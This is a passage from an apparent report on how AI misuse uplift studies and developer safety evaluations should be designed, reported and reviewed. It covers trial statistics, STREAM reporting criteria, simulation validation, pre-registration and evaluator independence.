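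- Funding and interests: who paid and what they sell. Readers then know in which direction to look for errors.
- Access for outside checkers. Without it, the other seven items depend on the publisher's word.

### Trials with human participants

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result. Researchers fill in the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the study period. A claim that won't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. RAND's hacking trial nearly fits, with only the confidence interval missing: among novices attempting the easiest chain of challenges, access to 2025 chatbots raised completion by 18 percentage points compared with working without AI. Filling in the template for Unit 42's hundredfold speed-up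 would make it obvious that the comparison is with other attackers on other networks.

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to test people alone, AI alone and both together. Besides uplift, this design gives a second ratio:

S = performance of people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

An S below 1 means that people using the AI do worse than the AI does alone. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, S was about 0.5 for novices on one set of questions.

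Even a well-designed trial can go wrong if the model's behavior changes while the trial is running. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. One, who was preparing a hacking study, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests. In a three-month trial, early and late participants could unknowingly use models that behave differently. Developers can prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of the study.

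The control group can also cheat, since chatbots are easy to access. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then succeeds 15% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from threefold to twofold. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested giving participants restricted laptops, monitoring their activity, and letting them admit to cheating without penalty after the study, so that researchers can exclude their data.

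The standards differ in how much proof they require. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger. They keep 0.05, want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. The table shows roughly how many people each approach requires per group for a 95% chance of detection.

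| Rise in success rate | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% (U = 5) | 77 | 117 |
| 5% to 10% (U = 2) | 715 | 1,090 |

The stricter threshold requires a trial about 50% larger, while detecting a doubling instead of a fivefold rise requires one more than nine times as large. Researchers should therefore put most of their effort into justifying the smallest effect they plan to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a U of 5 as an example, but a trial designed around that figure could easily miss a doubling. The dispute over thresholds matters less if researchers publish exact p-values, with and without corrections, and confidence intervals, because readers can then apply their own threshold.

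A study that claims a model is safe should test that claim separately. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. The Active Site laboratory trial can support a claim that AI added less than 15 percentage points to novices' success rate, but not a claim that it added less than 3.

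Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed description to statistical power, and argue that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a yes-or-no decision. Amazon's trial is a counterexample, because the company retrained its model when the radiological plans crossed a threshold. Researchers can combine the two approaches, however. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain why an effect occurred.

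### Developers' safety reports

AI developers usually publish their misuse tests in a report that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in these reports. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM criteria, which all three had helped to write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one developer supplied at least the minimum information, and for eight of those at least one supplied everything required. No developer met the other seven. These totals use the best result for each criterion across the three reports. The best-documented test in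 the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

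The seven unmet criteria included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's best performance, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last is the most useful for estimating risk, because how much an announcement should change the estimate depends on how likely the developer would have been to make the same announcement if the model were dangerous.

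These three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. There does not seem to be a comparable count for 2026 models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that measures how completely developers and others report their evaluations, but the system covers only results in its repository and does not yet track changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that five developers had published or updated safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

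Reports on human trials are no better. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public tests of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four reported that the effect was not significant without giving its size, and only one of the nine made its data available.

Official requirements cover part of the gap. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. They add that the usual methods mostly compare AI systems with each other and provide little information about users. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline on misuse, as Gupta and colleagues summarise it, calls for tests that resemble how people would really use a model. Aguirre and colleagues go further, recommending that regulators require developers to report potential uplift. These requirements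 and recommendations all concern companies that develop models, and a security company that stages an attack with somebody else's model has no comparable duty.

### Computed simulations

Engineers have long had to decide when to trust a computer model instead of a physical test. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging models of medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued similar guidance in 2023. Under both, the modeller first states which question the model will help to answer and what role it will play. The evidence required then depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

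The same phishing model could therefore need much stronger evidence for some uses than for others. If a company uses it to choose which of two mock emails to try first on real employees, an expert's guess at the click rates is enough, because the real test will soon show whether the guess was wrong. If the company uses it to decide whether to spend $2 million on email security, the company should at least measure click rates among its own staff. A regulator using the model to set rules for an industry would want it to have made successful predictions at several firms.

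V&V 40 also separates validation from verification, which checks that the program does its calculations correctly. A modeller could verify a phishing simulation by giving good and poor emails the same settings and confirming that the results differ by no more than chance. Simbian's model might pass this test, but its 20% click rate would still be an assumption. Validation data must also suit the intended use, so click rates from university volunteers would be weak evidence for a model of trained office staff.

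The FDA wrote its guidance for models based on physics or known biological mechanisms, and human behavior is harder to predict. FDA reviewers can also reject weak evidence, whereas a vendor can call its model illustrative and let others quote the output as fact. If the vendor states the model's intended use, readers can at least recognize that misuse. Murray and colleagues did this when they advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their cyberattack models.

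### Five studies compared

The table applies the eight items to five of the studies discussed so far. "Unknown" means the point is unclear, and it doesn't count as a failure.

| Item | Simbian's click model | Unit 42's staged attack | Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial | Amazon's trial | RAND's hacking trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and task | unmet | unmet | met | met | met |
| Matched baseline | unmet | unmet | met | unknown | met |
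| Source of human parameters | unmet | unmet | met | met | met |
| All runs, including failures | unmet | unmet | met | unmet | unknown |
| Model and date | unmet | unmet | met | unmet | met |
| Uncertainty | unmet | unmet | met | unmet | unknown |
| Funding and interests | met | met | unknown | met | met |
| Access for outside checkers | unmet | unmet | unknown | unmet | unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. Heiding and colleagues meet the baseline criterion because they assigned recipients at random and included emails by human experts, although the same team wrote the expert emails and built the AI program. They meet the human parameters criterion because they published the assumptions and sources behind their profit model. Amazon's baseline is marked unknown because its paper doesn't explain how people ended up in each group. The marks for RAND are based on its public summary,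 which names the models and the dates but gives no confidence intervals or number of dropouts.

The vendors do best at disclosing funding and interests, but only because publishing a study under a company's own name already reveals who paid for it. Disclosure helps readers decide where to look for problems, though it can't supply the missing runs.

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because strength on one item doesn't make up for a gap in another. It is more useful to ask what each study would need to do to meet its "unmet" items. Amazon could fix most of its gaps by adding a page, since it must know which model it tested, when the trial took place and how many red teams it excluded to reach 527 "usable" ones. Unit 42 could also describe its target and report how many runs it did, but disclosure can't supply a matched baseline if it never timed the same team without AI. Simbian would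 have to observe real employees.

A study can meet every item and still deserve little weight for the question at hand. RAND's trial does well in the table, but it tested chatbots from 2025, and RAND's retest showed how far agents had advanced since then. STREAM similarly warns that a developer can fully report a badly designed test.

### Details that are dangerous to publish

Developers have good reason to withhold test information that could help an attacker. But the number of runs, the date, the source of a click rate and the time a team needed without AI reveal no attack technique, so Unit 42 could have published all of them.

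STREAM allows the developer to black out sensitive details, such as which pathogen a question concerns. Alternatively, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Reviewers applying STREAM then don't penalise the omission.

A statement from outside reviewers is more useful when it includes details of what they found. If they write only "We reviewed the study and found it sound", readers have to trust the reviewers instead of the vendor. A statement that the reviewers had seen the logs of all 14 runs, of which three succeeded, would give readers a success rate without revealing how the attack worked.

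Confidential review also helps to show whether a study is being withheld because publishing it would be dangerous or because its results are embarrassing. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. An outsider can't tell which reason applies, or whether the results were just unwelcome, but a reviewer with access to the study could.

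Registering a study in advance is a further safeguard because it shows that a test took place even if the results stay secret. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a secure register, where independent experts review the methods before data collection and only authorised people can read the plans. If the institute also published the number of registered tests, readers could correct for selective publication.

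A vendor could still run ten private trials and register only the attack that worked. But the registered run would be a new test that could fail, so its result would be stronger evidence than the best of the original ten.

### Slow trials and fast models

Vendors don't need to repeat a full trial for every release, even though a model may be obsolete before its trial ends. A week of testing can show that a model has improved enough to justify a new trial, although it can't measure uplift. For example, SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. The model beat the human experts' scores on every test of biological knowledge.

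Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further and predicting uplift from benchmark scores, reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is high. They would fit a regression to past trials to estimate how much uplift rises with scores on a biology benchmark. This is a sensible long-term aim, but there is little data to fit. Only five of the nine tests in their list reported a figure for uplift, and those five all concerned biology and used different tasks. Several of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted shared sets of tasks, which would make later trials cheaper and their results easier to combine.

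Quick retests can miss a gradual increase in risk if each model is compared only with the one before. Suppose a developer treats an improvement below 25% as immaterial, and each new model makes attackers 20% more successful than the last. Every release passes, but after six releases attackers are about three times as successful as at the start (1.2^6 ≈ 3). One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by comparing every model with the original group that had no AI, as long as they occasionally check whether people without AI have improved too.

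### Evaluators who depend on vendors

Outside evaluators often need a vendor's permission to test an unreleased model, and sometimes its money. They may worry that publishing an unwelcome result will lose them future access. A contract can guarantee the right to publish, but the more an evaluator needs access, the less power it has to insist on one. Interviews by Paskov and colleagues suggest that the relationship can be one-sided. Only one of the 16 people they interviewed worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more.

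SecureBio follows a published set of principles based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has released reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. It plans to continue doing so "when necessary and helpful" for transparency. Under that wording, SecureBio could still publish selectively, and readers can't know what it found when it judged a report unnecessary. A public list of every assessment, with or without results, would let readers see which ones had no published report.

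Public funding removes one form of dependence on developers. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's hacking trial, so the models' developers had no influence as paying clients. The trial used publicly available models, which avoided the need for special access, but the models' safeguards interfered with the work. To test a model before release or without its safeguards, an evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore counts free access to a model as support that researchers should disclose, just like a grant.
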